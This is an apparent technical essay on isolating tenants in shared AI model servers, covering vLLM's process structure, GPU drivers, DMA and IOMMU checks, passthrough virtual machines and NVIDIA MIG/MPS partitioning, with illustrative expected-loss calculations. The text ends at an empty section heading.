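# Hardware-enforced compartments in multi-tenant AI serving

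## How a shared model server works and how a fault spreads

Multi-tenant AI serving means running AI models for many customers, or tenants, on the same machines. Each tenant sends requests over a network, and a server runs a model on each request and returns the output. The server consists of a host and accelerators. The host includes the CPU, main memory, operating system and any hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). The accelerators are GPUs or similar chips that do the model's arithmetic. Operators share these machines largely to reduce costs. *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey by Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), describes severe underuse of hardware where each service has whole GPUs to itself.

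Unrelated tenants on a shared model server depend on the same processes and driver, and sometimes the same chip, so a flaw in one of these can expose one tenant's data to another or stop everyone's work. Hardware-enforced compartments are meant to limit that damage. A compartment is a part of a system that can reach only the memory, devices and functions that the operator has granted it. In a hardware-enforced compartment, a chip checks each access, so the limit does not depend on the software inside working correctly. Where such compartments would help depends on what each component of a server handles and what it is allowed to do.

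### The path of one request

vLLM, an open-source model server, is a convenient example because its developers document its structure. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* divides the work among three kinds of process: an API server that faces the network, an engine core that schedules requests, and one worker for each GPU. A single copy of a model spread over four GPUs therefore needs six processes.

A request arrives at the API server, the front end, which converts the text into tokens (numbers that stand for words or fragments of words) and passes them to an engine core. The API server handles every tenant's prompt and output in readable form. It needs permission to accept network connections and pass requests on, but it often gives callers access to other functions too. vLLM's *Security* documentation lists control functions on the same web server that need no API key, even when the operator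 has set one. Anyone who can reach them can pause generation, abort requests in progress or replace the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The developers advise operators to put the server behind a proxy that allows only the intended functions. They also warn that traffic between machines in a deployment is insecure by default and belongs on an isolated network.

*Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes what happens to the request next. The engine core puts it in a queue and then works in steps. At each step, the scheduler picks which requests will run and reserves memory for their KV cache, which stores intermediate results for tokens the model has already read so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. vLLM divides this memory into blocks of 16 tokens and keeps the free blocks, often hundreds of thousands of them, in one pool for all requests. The scheduler therefore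 holds the tokens of every active request and a table of which blocks belong to which request. It can delay a request or take away its memory, and a wrong entry in the table could expose one tenant's cached results to another.

The worker holds the weights and the KV cache in the accelerator's memory. It copies the inputs for the step from main memory to the accelerator and runs the model on the whole batch at once. Gordic explains that, for efficiency, vLLM joins all the sequences in a batch into one long "super sequence" and uses position indices and masks to keep each sequence to its own tokens. Two tenants in the same batch therefore share one process, one set of buffers and one pass through the model. Only vLLM's bookkeeping separates them, with no hardware check, because a single process is working on its own memory.

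Some of the data also outlive the request. When two prompts begin with the same text, vLLM by default reuses the cached blocks for that text, even if the first request has finished. The finished request's blocks go back to the pool, but their contents stay usable until another request needs the space. An operator can attach a "cache salt" to requests so that only those with the same salt share blocks. Noor and colleagues count cache sharing among the ways prompts can leak between tenants. They say a long conversation or document can take up tens of gigabytes of accelerator memory.

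After each pass, the worker selects the next token for every sequence. The engine core checks for completed requests and sends the new tokens back towards the front end, which streams the text to the tenant. The cycle then repeats for the next token. *Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) points out that in every mainstream serving system the host CPU directs each of these rounds, including batching, cache management and the dispatch of work to the GPU. A fault in the host can therefore affect generation at any token.

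### Direct memory access and the kernel-mode driver

A driver connects the worker to the accelerator. NVIDIA's driver has two parts, and Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) captured and decoded their traffic in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*. The user-space part runs inside the worker process with only that process's rights. It writes commands into a buffer, adds the buffer's address and length to a queue, and writes to a "doorbell" register on the GPU. The GPU then fetches the queue entry and the commands itself. The kernel-mode driver, which runs inside the operating system kernel with the kernel's rights, takes no part in this exchange, which saves time. But the worker can reach the doorbell only after the kernel-mode driver has mapped it into the worker's address space. Other memory mappings also go through the kernel-mode driver,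 so it sets the limits within which all later commands run.

The GPU's fetch uses direct memory access (DMA), in which the CPU sets up a transfer and the device then reads or writes main memory itself. The accelerator can keep computing while the data move. Accelerators rely on DMA because they need so much data. In vLLM's example, a model with 405 billion parameters has about 810 GB of weights, or some 50 GB for each of 16 GPUs.

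The drawback is that DMA bypasses the usual memory protection. An ordinary program uses virtual addresses, which the CPU translates through page tables that keep the program out of other programs' memory. *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, a manual for Linux driver writers by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, explains that a device's transfers do not go through this system. On simple machines, the device uses physical addresses directly, so only correct instructions keep it out of the rest of main memory. On many others, hardware called an IOMMU translates and checks the addresses the device uses. Either way, the driver sets up the buffer, requests the mapping and tells the device which address to use.

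The kernel-mode driver has similar power over the accelerator's own memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that on NVIDIA GPUs this driver allocates memory, builds the GPU's page tables, switches between the programs that take turns on the chip, and keeps processes on the GPU separate. The paper defines a privileged party on a GPU as one with powers equivalent to this driver's, such as access to any part of GPU memory. Encrypting stored data or network traffic is little help here because, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) notes, code and data have to be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them.

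One copy of the driver normally serves every accelerator that a host operating system controls. Containers do not change this, because a container is a packaged set of processes that has its own view of the system but shares the operating system kernel with other containers on the host. *PAGE404* (2026) considers tenants who each have a container and a separate hardware slice of a GPU but still call the same kernel-mode driver. An attacker who takes control of that driver can reach the host's memory and every tenant's data on the accelerators.

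A driver flaw that NVIDIA published in May 2026 suggests how this might happen. According to NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), a public vulnerability record, the kernel-mode layer of the driver lacked an authorisation check, so a local user with few rights could gain improper access to GPU resources. The flaw affected both data-centre products and consumer cards. NVIDIA scored it 7.8 out of 10 and rated the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation at the time, so this is evidence only of what a driver flaw makes possible. The repair also affects everyone who shares the machine. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, told administrators to update shared GPU systems first and warned that some updates might require restarting workloads or rebooting.

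### Disclosure, tampering and loss of service

NVIDIA's three ratings correspond to three harms, and a barrier against one may not prevent another. Disclosure means someone reads data they have no right to, such as another tenant's prompts, cached results or private model weights. Tampering means an attacker or a fault changes that data. Noor and colleagues treat silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong results without reporting an error, as normal in large installations. Loss of service means the work stops or slows until it is useless.

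Loss of service spreads the most easily, and experiments show it spreading between programs that never read each other's data. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) is software that lets several processes run on one GPU at once. *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025) explains that MPS merges these processes into a shared GPU context, so an error in one task can bring down the rest. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) tested this by injecting faults from one process while another served a language model on the same GPU. The model server crashed immediately. With the paper's own isolation mechanism switched on, the server's throughput stayed level with that of a fault-free run. In a further test, a model spread over two GPUs answered all 471 requests correctly while a neighbouring process failed on one of the GPUs.

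The other case involves no fault of any kind. Siavashi and colleagues ran vLLM on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and, on the same host, a program that compresses a large file. Under the heavier of two compression loads, the model's throughput fell from 7,475 to 1,961 tokens per second. The slowest one per cent of requests had waited at least 150 milliseconds for their first token; now they waited about 21 seconds or longer. The two programs were competing for the CPU's caches and other shared parts, and neither broke an access rule. Memory protection alone would not have prevented it. (Dedicating processor cores to vLLM reduced the damage considerably, though in a separate test with different traffic throughput still fell by 16%.)

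### Least privilege and the blast radius

Norton (2016), in *Hardware support for compartmentalisation*, a Cambridge dissertation, sets out what compartments must do. They must isolate memory, so that one compartment can neither read nor write another's data. They must also keep any compartment from monopolising a resource, control which system services each can use, and still let compartments communicate. A model server needs that communication to get a prompt from the front end to the accelerator, but each opening that lets the prompt through can also let in bad input.

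The boundaries should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the rights its task requires. A front end has to read prompts but does not need to change weights. A worker needs its own accelerator and no general access to the network. A kernel-mode driver has far more rights than it needs, because it can access all of the host's memory and controlling a GPU does not require that.

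Norton defines the trusted computing base as all the hardware and software that must be correct for the security properties to hold. A flaw there is worse than a flaw in an application because it compromises the whole system, and it tends to be more disruptive to repair. Norton compares this to the Titanic, which had sixteen watertight compartments but sank because, once five had flooded and the ship tilted, water ran over the tops of the walls. The driver plays a similar role in a model server, since processes that are otherwise well separated may all share it.

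To compare designs it helps to put numbers on this. Let B(c), the blast radius of a component c, be the set of assets that an attacker or a fault can reach or disable once c is compromised. Let p(c) be the probability that this happens in a given period, say a year. Then

**expected loss = Σ p(c) × |B(c)|**

where the sum runs over all components and |B(c)| is the number of assets in the set. Some attackers will break into a process and go on from there to the driver. Such an incident belongs under the driver only, or the sum would count the same tenants twice.

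An illustrative server has eight tenants and four accelerators. Each accelerator has one model-server process, which serves two tenants and, for simplicity, combines the scheduler and the worker. One kernel-mode driver controls all four accelerators. The server has no internal barriers, so a compromised process exposes two tenants and a compromised driver exposes all eight. If each process has a probability p of compromise and the driver a probability q, the expected loss is 4 × p × 2 + q × 8, or 8p + 8q. If p and q are both 1% a year, an invented figure, the expected loss is 0.16 tenants a year. The driver, one of five components, accounts for half of it.

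This measure is rough. It weights every tenant equally, and it counts four incidents with two victims each the same as one incident that hits all eight tenants, which many operators would consider worse. It also omits the front end, which operators can run on another machine. If all eight tenants shared a front end on this server, it would add a term like the driver's. The count is the same for all three harms in the example, but it can differ between them. Gu and colleagues note that encrypted GPU environments protect confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so whoever controls the host can still shut down every tenant.

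Compartments reduce the loss by shrinking B(c), but they do little to reduce p(c). A barrier that needs new privileged code also enlarges the trusted computing base, which can offset part of the benefit.

Four designs try to improve on the baseline: a virtual machine with a whole accelerator for each tenant, an accelerator that the hardware divides between tenants, an encrypted environment that can prove to a tenant what it is running, and fine-grained compartments built on capabilities, which are pointers that include limits on their own use. Their advocates disagree about whether an IOMMU can contain a compromised accelerator, whether partitions on one chip really separate tenants, and whether breaches begin in the hardware at all or in drivers and configuration. It is also unclear how much of a least-privilege design current hardware can support.

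## The case for one virtual machine and one whole accelerator per tenant

The most conservative of the four designs gives each tenant a virtual machine with its own operating system and at least one whole accelerator. The hypervisor lets the virtual machine control the accelerator directly, an arrangement called passthrough, and an IOMMU limits the main memory the accelerator can reach. *MaLV-OS* (Bitchebe and Balmau, 2025) reports that passthrough is the most common way to give virtual machines a GPU in public clouds.

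With passthrough, each tenant's virtual machine runs its own copy of the kernel-mode driver, instead of all tenants sharing one on the host. An attacker who takes over one copy gets that tenant's memory and accelerator, but must still defeat the hypervisor or the IOMMU to reach other tenants.

### What the design has in its favour

The interface between tenants can be very narrow. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a hypervisor that has no network stack, general-purpose file system, device drivers or shell. It starts and stops virtual machines, divides memory and processor cores among them, and assigns devices such as GPUs. Separate cards with their own processors handle networking and storage. AWS argues that omitting so much from the hypervisor eliminates whole classes of bugs, including privilege escalation through a driver. This is a vendor's account of its own product,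 though AWS (2026) cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group that affirmed its claims. AWS also says it has mathematically verified the Nitro Isolation Engine, the code that separates virtual machines, for properties such as memory safety, but a proof about that code does not cover a GPU's firmware.

Operators who run their own hosts can also keep some of the GPU vendor's software off them. According to NVIDIA's *Using GPU Pass-Through*, a host that passes all its GPUs through does not need NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, the software that shares GPUs between virtual machines.

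The design also avoids the need to isolate concurrent tenants inside the accelerator. *Glider* (Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach, 2014) points out that a GPU's accesses to its own memory do not pass through the IOMMU. A GPU that serves several tenants at once therefore needs its own means of keeping them apart. When one tenant has the whole GPU, its memory holds only that tenant's weights and cached results, and a crash on the chip stops only that tenant's work. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* argues more broadly that sharing as little critical hardware as possible can protect customers from kinds of attack that nobody has yet made practical.

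Models and accelerators need no changes, and the tenant installs the same driver and model server as on a physical machine. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (Belkhiri and Dagenais, 2024) describes the GPU performance as close to that of a physical machine.

Giving each tenant a whole accelerator may not reduce the expected loss. The illustrative server in the previous section had eight tenants on four accelerators and an expected loss of 8p + 8q, where p and q were the yearly probabilities that a model-server process and the driver would be compromised. With one accelerator per tenant, there would be eight accelerators, eight processes and eight copies of the driver. If each copy were as likely to be compromised as the shared driver, the expected loss would still be 8p + 8q. The only gain would be that no driver incident could affect more than one tenant.

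But each copy now handles one tenant's work instead of eight tenants'. Suppose that the probability of compromise is proportional to the number of tenants who can reach a component. Each process then has a probability of p/2 and each driver q/8. The hypervisor, which is new and which all eight tenants depend on, adds its own probability h:

**expected loss = 8 × p/2 + 8 × q/8 + 8 × h = 4p + q + 8h**

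If p and q are still 1%, which is an invented figure, the loss is 0.05 + 8h tenants a year, compared with 0.16 before. The design is better if h is below about 1.4%, which is why its advocates care so much about keeping hypervisors small.

### How an IOMMU checks a request

The hypervisor controls what the CPU can reach on a tenant's behalf, and the IOMMU controls what the accelerator can reach by DMA. Besta (2015), in *Active Access*, traces a request through Intel's version:

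1. The device issues a read or write to a device address, also called an I/O virtual address, in a PCI Express packet.
2. The IOMMU identifies the device from the packet's header and finds the page table for that device. It keeps recent results of this lookup in a cache and otherwise consults tables in main memory.
3. It looks for the address in the IOTLB, a cache of recent translations. If the address is missing, the IOMMU walks the page table to find the physical address, and the IOTLB keeps the result for next time.
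4. It checks two bits in the entry, one that permits reads and one that permits writes.
5. If the entry permits the access, the IOMMU forwards the request to the physical address. Otherwise it blocks the request, tries to record a fault in a log and interrupts the CPU so that the operating system can respond.

*IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability* (Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an emulated Linux machine, in which the device address 0xff528000 maps to the physical address 0xe670000. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number.) The mapping belonged to a network card, but an accelerator's requests work the same way.

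Suppose the device reads address 0xff528040. Memory is divided into 4 KB pages, so the last 12 bits of the address, the final three digits 040, only give a position within the page and stay unchanged (Tiemann, Eisenbarth and Weissman, 2023, *IOTLB-SC*). In a four-level page table, the rest of the address selects entry 0 at the first level, then entries 3, 506 and 296 at the next three. The last entry contains the physical page address 0xe670000 and permits reading, so the IOMMU adds the position 040 and forwards the read to 0xe670040.

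Suppose the device instead reads 0xff529040, one page further on, where the driver has mapped nothing. The walk goes through the same entries at the first three levels but reaches entry 297 in the last table, which is empty, so the IOMMU blocks the read. The device cannot avoid this check by using a physical address it happens to know, such as 0xe670040, because the IOMMU would treat that as a device address too and look it up in the same page tables.

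### Domains, groups and interrupts

A domain is a set of address mappings and access rights. Several devices can share one, though Rajapaksha and colleagues note that each device usually has its own. If tenants A and B have separate domains, the same device address can map to A's memory for A's accelerator and to B's memory for B's accelerator, and neither domain maps the other tenant's pages.

Separate domains work only if the IOMMU receives every request and can identify the device that sent it. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page gives several cases where this fails. Two functions on one card may exchange data internally. A bridge may redirect traffic between devices before it reaches the IOMMU, and an older type of bridge makes requests from all the devices behind it look like its own. Linux therefore puts devices into IOMMU groups, each the smallest set of devices that the system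 can isolate from all the others. A group can have only one owner for DMA.

In the documentation's example, device 06:0d.0 shares group 26 with its neighbour 06:0d.1 because both are behind such a bridge. A user who wants one device must detach both from the host's drivers. Two accelerators in the same group cannot go to different tenants, whatever entries the page tables have. Operators therefore need to check the groups on a server before they sell its accelerators separately. The test server that Tiemann and colleagues used had its NVIDIA GPU in a group of its own, as this design requires.

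Devices also interrupt the CPU, for example to report that a batch of work is complete. A PCI Express device usually does this by writing a message to a reserved range of addresses, which on x86 processors starts at 0xfee00000. The message specifies a processor core and the kind of interrupt to deliver. These writes bypass the page table for ordinary memory, so a tenant who controls a device could use it to send false interrupts to the host or to another virtual machine.

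Interrupt remapping prevents this. The hypervisor lists the interrupts that each device may raise in a second table, and the device's message contains only an index into that table. The hardware checks that the entry belongs to the sending device, then delivers the interrupt listed there. Amiri Sani and colleagues observe that when a device runs one job at a time, every interrupt belongs to whoever is using it. Giving each accelerator only one tenant therefore keeps the table simple.

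### How a hypervisor passes an accelerator through

On Linux, the hypervisor uses VFIO, a framework that gives ordinary programs direct access to devices behind an IOMMU. On the host, a virtual machine with a passed-through accelerator runs as a program that contains a device driver.

The host first detaches the accelerator from its normal driver and attaches it to a VFIO driver. It must also detach every other device in the accelerator's IOMMU group from host drivers. The hypervisor then opens the group, chooses the type of IOMMU protection and sets up the mappings. Each mapping specifies a block of the hypervisor program's memory, a device address, a size and the permitted operations. The Linux documentation's example maps 1 MB from device address 0, so the device can use only addresses 0x0 to 0xfffff.

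For a virtual machine, the hypervisor normally maps all of the guest's memory at the addresses the guest's operating system treats as physical, so the driver in the guest can program the accelerator as it would on a real machine. The host cannot move or reassign that memory while the virtual machine runs, because the accelerator may use any part of it at any time. Finally, the hypervisor connects the accelerator's registers and interrupts to the virtual machine and resets the device.

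IOMMUFD, a newer Linux interface, requires a program to claim a device for DMA before using it, and the claim fails if someone else already owns a device in the same group. VFIO can run without an IOMMU, which lets the device reach any physical memory, but Linux allows this only after an administrator turns on a setting with "unsafe" in its name. An operator who advertises passthrough has therefore not shown that tenants are isolated unless the IOMMU is also on.

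### Why mappings must go before memory is reused

When a transfer ends or a virtual machine shuts down, the operating system deletes the mappings. But the IOTLB may still hold copies, which a device can use to keep accessing the old physical address. If the system has already given that memory to another tenant, the device can read or overwrite that tenant's data. The system must therefore tell the IOMMU to discard its copies, a step called invalidation.

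In strict mode, the operating system waits for the invalidation each time it removes a mapping. Rajapaksha and colleagues measured an average of 2,548 processor cycles for each one on an Intel server and 6,968 on an AMD server. At those processors' clock speeds, that is about 1.1 and 2.5 microseconds. Network drivers can add and remove millions of mappings a second, so the delay adds up. In deferred mode, Linux collects the requests and clears the cache once it has more than 256 of them or 10 milliseconds have passed, whichever comes first. The researchers compared the modes on a link between two Intel servers with a capacity of 200 gigabits per second:

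| Mode | When the device loses access to released memory | Throughput (gigabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| No IOMMU | Never | 197.9 |
| Deferred invalidation | Within about 10 milliseconds | 197.7 |
| Strict invalidation | Before the memory is free for reuse | 140.4 |

Strict mode reduced throughput by 29%, while deferred mode barely reduced it. But deferred mode lets the device keep using memory for a time after its access should have ended. Lei writes in the help text for a Linux patch that the kernel guarantees the flush only before it reuses the *device* address. The physical memory may be reassigned before then. Rajapaksha and colleagues showed this on their emulated machine with the mapping from the earlier example. The driver released the page at 0xe670000, Linux gave it to a storage device, and a malicious network card read the storage device's data through the old address 0xff528000.

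The window is small. If each request in the queue releases one 4 KB page, 256 requests cover 1 MB, although Linux keeps a separate queue for each processor core. But a fast device can easily read 1 MB in 10 milliseconds.

Engineers have accepted this trade-off for years. In *PCI*, an early patch for Intel's IOMMU, Gross reported that batching recovered 15 to 20% of the performance lost to the IOMMU in a network test, but conceded that it weakened the protection "a bit". In *iommu*, Righi (2020) made deferred mode the default in Ubuntu's kernel for AWS to speed up some Arm-based machines, calling it reasonable in that environment but unsuitable for the generic kernel.

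The choice is easier for one virtual machine per tenant than the network figures suggest, because the mappings can stay in place from the time the virtual machine starts until it stops. The host then doesn't have to invalidate mappings for each of the accelerator's transfers. It can accept the delay of strict invalidation at shutdown, when the memory is about to pass to someone else. However, a fixed mapping doesn't protect the guest from its own accelerator, which can reach all of the virtual machine's memory. A guest that wants to expose only the buffers in use has to map and unmap them one by one, which brings back the invalidation overhead.

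### Moving an accelerator to the next tenant

Tenants in this design may use the same accelerator one after another, but not at the same time. The departing tenant's weights, prompts and cached results may still be in the accelerator's memory. Commands may be waiting in the accelerator's queues, its registers and page tables still hold the old settings, and a DMA transfer may be under way. Copies of the tenant's data in the host's memory also need erasing before another virtual machine gets those pages.

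To hand over an accelerator safely, the host first stops the virtual machine and the accelerator's DMA. It then removes the mappings, waits for the invalidation, clears the memory on both sides and resets the accelerator. In the manual for Fabric Manager, the software that manages the links between GPUs in its large servers, NVIDIA tells operators to reset the GPUs and their switches before a virtual machine starts and again after it shuts down. Doing both is sensible because the reset before startup may catch something that a failed shutdown left behind. But "reset" covers several operations, and restarting a device's processors does not necessarily erase its tens of gigabytes of memory. Operators need to confirm that the memory has been erased or overwrite it themselves.

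Resets can also fail. CloudRift, a cloud company, published a log from a passed-through NVIDIA GPU that had unfinished transactions. Linux timed out waiting for them and then attempted the reset anyway. One company's report does not show how common the fault is, but an operator should not give a GPU in that state to a new tenant. On some newer systems, the hypervisor must also wait for the GPU to become ready after a successful reset before mapping the GPU's memory.

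AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems* warns that resetting one GPU in a linked set can interrupt the others. AMD recommends passthrough as one way to limit access to devices, but even with passthrough, two tenants with GPUs in the same linked set could interrupt each other's service.

Firmware needs separate protection because changes to it can survive a reset. AWS uses a dedicated chip to stop the main processors from rewriting firmware on the server's main board, even when a customer rents the whole machine without a hypervisor. An accelerator's firmware needs an equivalent safeguard, such as a check that the manufacturer has signed each update.

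### What the design costs

Critics object most to idle capacity. Demand for a model rises and falls, and *WarmServe* (2025) describes significant underuse when operators assign a fixed set of GPUs to each model. Bitchebe and Balmau measured GPU use between 18% and 62% while training three models on a server with eight NVIDIA V100s. They quote $24.48 an hour for a comparable AWS machine, or about $3 per GPU. At 18% use, an hour of actual computation on one GPU costs about $17.

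Passthrough accounts for only part of this. The 62% figure came from a physical server without a hypervisor, where the GPUs were also idle for much of the time. On average, GPU use was 27% lower in virtual machines and training took 13% longer. The worst case was an image model on eight GPUs, which took 37% longer. Bitchebe and Balmau attribute the delay to preparing the data on the CPU, which virtualisation slows down, and they cite older studies that found almost no overhead from passthrough itself. They expect larger gaps on newer GPUs but did not test any. Their results are also for training, so they are only a rough guide to the slowdown when serving a language model. Serving needs much less data preparation, but the CPU directs every step of generation.

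Allocation is also coarse under full passthrough. NVIDIA's manual allows virtual machines with one, two, four, eight or sixteen GPUs on A100 systems, but only one or eight on H100 and B200 systems, where a GPU on its own loses its fast links to the others. A tenant whose model needs two linked H100s must take eight and leave six idle. NVIDIA also offers an arrangement in which a permanent service virtual machine manages the switches between GPUs for all tenants. This allows intermediate sizes, but every tenant then depends on the service virtual machine. An operator cannot easily correct a bad allocation later, because NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* rules out live migration (moving a running virtual machine to another server) for GPUs in passthrough.

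The third drawback is the delay from address translation. Each time an address is missing from the IOTLB, the IOMMU has to read the page table from memory, and a fast device may have to wait. At Netdev (2024), a conference on Linux networking, speakers reported throughput losses of up to 20% from such misses. *Evaluating IOMMU-Based Shared Virtual Addressing for RISC-V Embedded Heterogeneous SoCs* (2025) tested a small embedded system with very slow memory and found overheads of 17.6% for a computation that reused its data heavily and 81.3% for one that read memory constantly. With a shared cache, the overhead fell below 2% in every test. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) identifies competition between devices behind the same IOMMU as another source of delay, so tenants with separate accelerators can still slow each other down. Tiemann and colleagues also found that the shared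 IOTLB can leak information through timing.

Defenders rightly point out that the hypervisor can use large pages to reduce translation overhead, because a virtual machine's memory map is large and rarely changes. Mapping 64 GB takes about 16.8 million entries with 4 KB pages but only 64 with 1 GB pages, so the IOTLB can cover far more memory with the same number of entries. *Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection* (Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work each miss requires rather than only trying to reduce the number of misses. The paper reports that this nearly eliminates the overhead of the strictest protection, with small changes to the operating system and none to the hardware.

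The design is more mature on some platforms than on others. VFIO has supported ordinary PCI Express GPUs for years, but NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module, needed a special VFIO driver. NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations* lists Linux 6.9 as the first version to include it. New accelerators may need similar additions, and each one adds code to the host kernel.

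The answer on idle capacity is weaker. An operator can give each model whole GPUs and change the number with demand, as *WarmServe* does. Each copy of a model then has a GPU's full memory, which leaves more room for its KV cache than sharing a GPU would. But starting a new copy takes time, so requests in a sudden burst may wait, and moving a GPU between tenants also requires a reset and a memory wipe. This can work for a customer who rents GPUs by the hour and keeps them busy. It suits a service with thousands of small customers much less well, because that service fills its GPUs by batching many customers' requests together, which separate virtual machines make impossible.

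## The case for dividing one accelerator between tenants in hardware

Many models leave most of an accelerator unused. A model with 8 billion parameters, at one byte each, has about 8 GB of weights, while NVIDIA lists 279 GB of memory for each GPU in its GB300 system. The KV cache needs memory too, but a service with few users may never fill the rest. Noor and colleagues note that some services run out of GPU memory while the compute units sit idle, and others run out of compute while memory sits unused. St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026), in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, compare accelerators to factory machines, which lose value too quickly to be left idle.

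*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) assumes a rental price of $4 an hour for an NVIDIA B200. With passthrough, one tenant pays all of it. If the operator divides the GPU into seven parts and rents out every one, each part costs about 57 cents an hour. With only three tenants, each pays $1.33. How much separation the tenants give up for this saving depends on how they share the chip.

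### Time-slicing and the Multi-Process Service

With time-slicing, the GPU runs one program for a short period, then stops it and switches to the next. Each program normally has its own GPU context, which NVIDIA's *Concepts* page likens to a process on a CPU, with a separate address space. Time-slicing lets other tenants use the GPU when one has no work, but if a model is too small to fill the chip, the spare compute units stay idle during its turn. The programs also share the same GPU memory, so one can take space that another needs.

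The Multi-Process Service (MPS) avoids leaving units idle by running several programs at once. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, each program has its own GPU address space, so an ordinary read or write cannot reach another program's data. An operator can cap the share of the GPU that a program uses, but the cap does not reserve that share for the program. Two programs may still run on the same streaming multiprocessor (SM), the basic unit that executes a GPU's instructions, and they compete for cache and memory bandwidth.

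Under MPS, a fatal fault in one program can end others that share no GPU with it. In NVIDIA's example, program A runs on GPU 0, B on GPUs 0 and 1, C on GPU 1 and D on GPU 2. A fatal fault in A also ends B, which shares GPU 0 with A, and C, which shares GPU 1 with B. Only D continues. MPS then refuses new programs on GPUs 0 and 1 until A, B and C have all exited. Killing a program before its GPU work has finished can also hang other programs or corrupt their results.

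By default, all programs under one MPS server must belong to the same operating-system user. MPS also has a mode for several users, but NVIDIA warns that it drops the isolation between them. MPS therefore suits one tenant with several small programs better than it suits several tenants.

NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* page describes a mode in which each program gets streaming multiprocessors (SMs) that no other program can use. Starting with release r610, the driver can trace an SM fault to the program using that SM and stop only that program. NVIDIA calls this partial isolation and does not guarantee that it contains every fault. Programs also can't borrow each other's idle SMs in this mode, so some capacity is wasted.

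### What belongs to a MIG instance

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip itself into eight memory slices and seven slices of SMs. Each memory slice includes part of the cache and the memory controllers that serve it, so it provides about an eighth of the bandwidth as well as the capacity. A GPU instance combines one or more slices of each kind with some of the chip's engines, such as the copy engines that perform DMA.

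When a program in an instance reads memory, the request leaves an SM through a port on the crossbar, the switch between the SMs and the cache. It then passes through a cache bank and, if the data are not there, a memory controller and an address bus. According to NVIDIA's MIG manual (2025), each of these parts belongs to only one instance. Another instance that reads memory constantly should therefore not be able to take the first instance's bandwidth or push its data out of the cache.

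An operator can subdivide a GPU instance into compute instances, which have their own SMs but share the GPU instance's memory and engines. Tenants whose memory must be separated in hardware therefore need separate GPU instances.

All the instances still share one connection to the host, one power supply and the same management firmware. Some engines are too few to give one to every instance. An H100, for example, has a single optical-flow accelerator, which tracks motion in video, and NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* page shows that only one instance can have it. A later section covers leaks that researchers have measured between instances through the parts they share.

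MIG is available mainly on data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* page lists up to seven instances on the A100 (Ampere generation), the H100 and H200 (Hopper), and the B200 and GB200 (Blackwell). The smaller A30 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards allow up to four. NVIDIA's product page also names Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Ada-generation cards don't support MIG (Aun, Liew and colleagues, *Token-as-a-Utility*, 2026), so operators can share them only by other means.

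Fixed slices can leave some capacity idle, which sharing was supposed to prevent. On an H100 with 80 GB, seven of the smallest instances use all the compute slices but only 70 GB of the memory. If each tenant needs 20 GB, four instances use all the memory but only four of the seven compute slices, and the other three slices, 43% of the compute, can't be used because no memory is left. The position of each instance on the chip also limits which others can fit beside it. *MIG Partitioning, Placement Geometry, and Stranded Capacity* (Denneman, 2026) discusses how these placement rules affect utilisation.

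The operator can change the layout only when the affected hardware is idle. NVIDIA suggests running seven small instances for light inference by day and one large instance for training at night. That works for a predictable daily cycle, but a tenant whose traffic doubles in a few minutes can't simply take over a neighbour's unused slice.

### Virtual GPUs and containers

A virtual GPU is a share of a physical GPU that appears to a virtual machine as a separate device. The tenant's operating system runs its own guest driver, while NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager on the host manages the physical GPU. NVIDIA offers three kinds: a time-sliced virtual GPU takes turns with others on the whole chip, a MIG-backed one occupies a full GPU instance, and a third kind takes turns with others inside one instance. According to an NVIDIA technical brief, an IOMMU protects the virtual machines' main memory,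 as it does with passthrough.

Operators can also give MIG instances to containers, which is simpler because it needs no hypervisor. AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* describes this for Amazon's managed container service. However, the containers still share the host's kernel-mode driver, which carries the risk described in the first section.

The illustrative server with eight tenants and four accelerators makes the difference easier to see. Suppose each accelerator now has two MIG instances, and each tenant has a separate model server with a yearly probability p/2 of compromise. With containers, a compromise of the shared driver still exposes all eight tenants, with probability q. Let g be the probability that the hardware division of one accelerator fails and exposes its two tenants to each other. Then

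**expected loss with containers = 8 × p/2 + 8 × q + 4 × g × 2 = 4p + 8q + 8g**

With virtual machines, each guest driver serves one tenant and has a probability of q/8, as in the previous section. But all eight tenants depend on the hypervisor, with probability h, and on the Virtual GPU Manager, with probability m:

**expected loss with virtual machines = 4p + q + 8h + 8m + 8g**

If p and q are again 1%, the loss is 0.12 + 8g tenants a year with containers and 0.05 + 8(h + m + g) with virtual machines. Virtual machines are better if h + m is below about 0.9%. Giving each tenant a whole accelerator led to a loss of 0.05 + 8h but required eight accelerators. MIG-backed virtual GPUs need only four, but they add the risks m and g. The risk m is not necessarily tiny, because the Virtual GPU Manager is privileged host software that controls a shared GPU, much like an ordinary kernel-mode driver.

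### Which faults stay inside an instance

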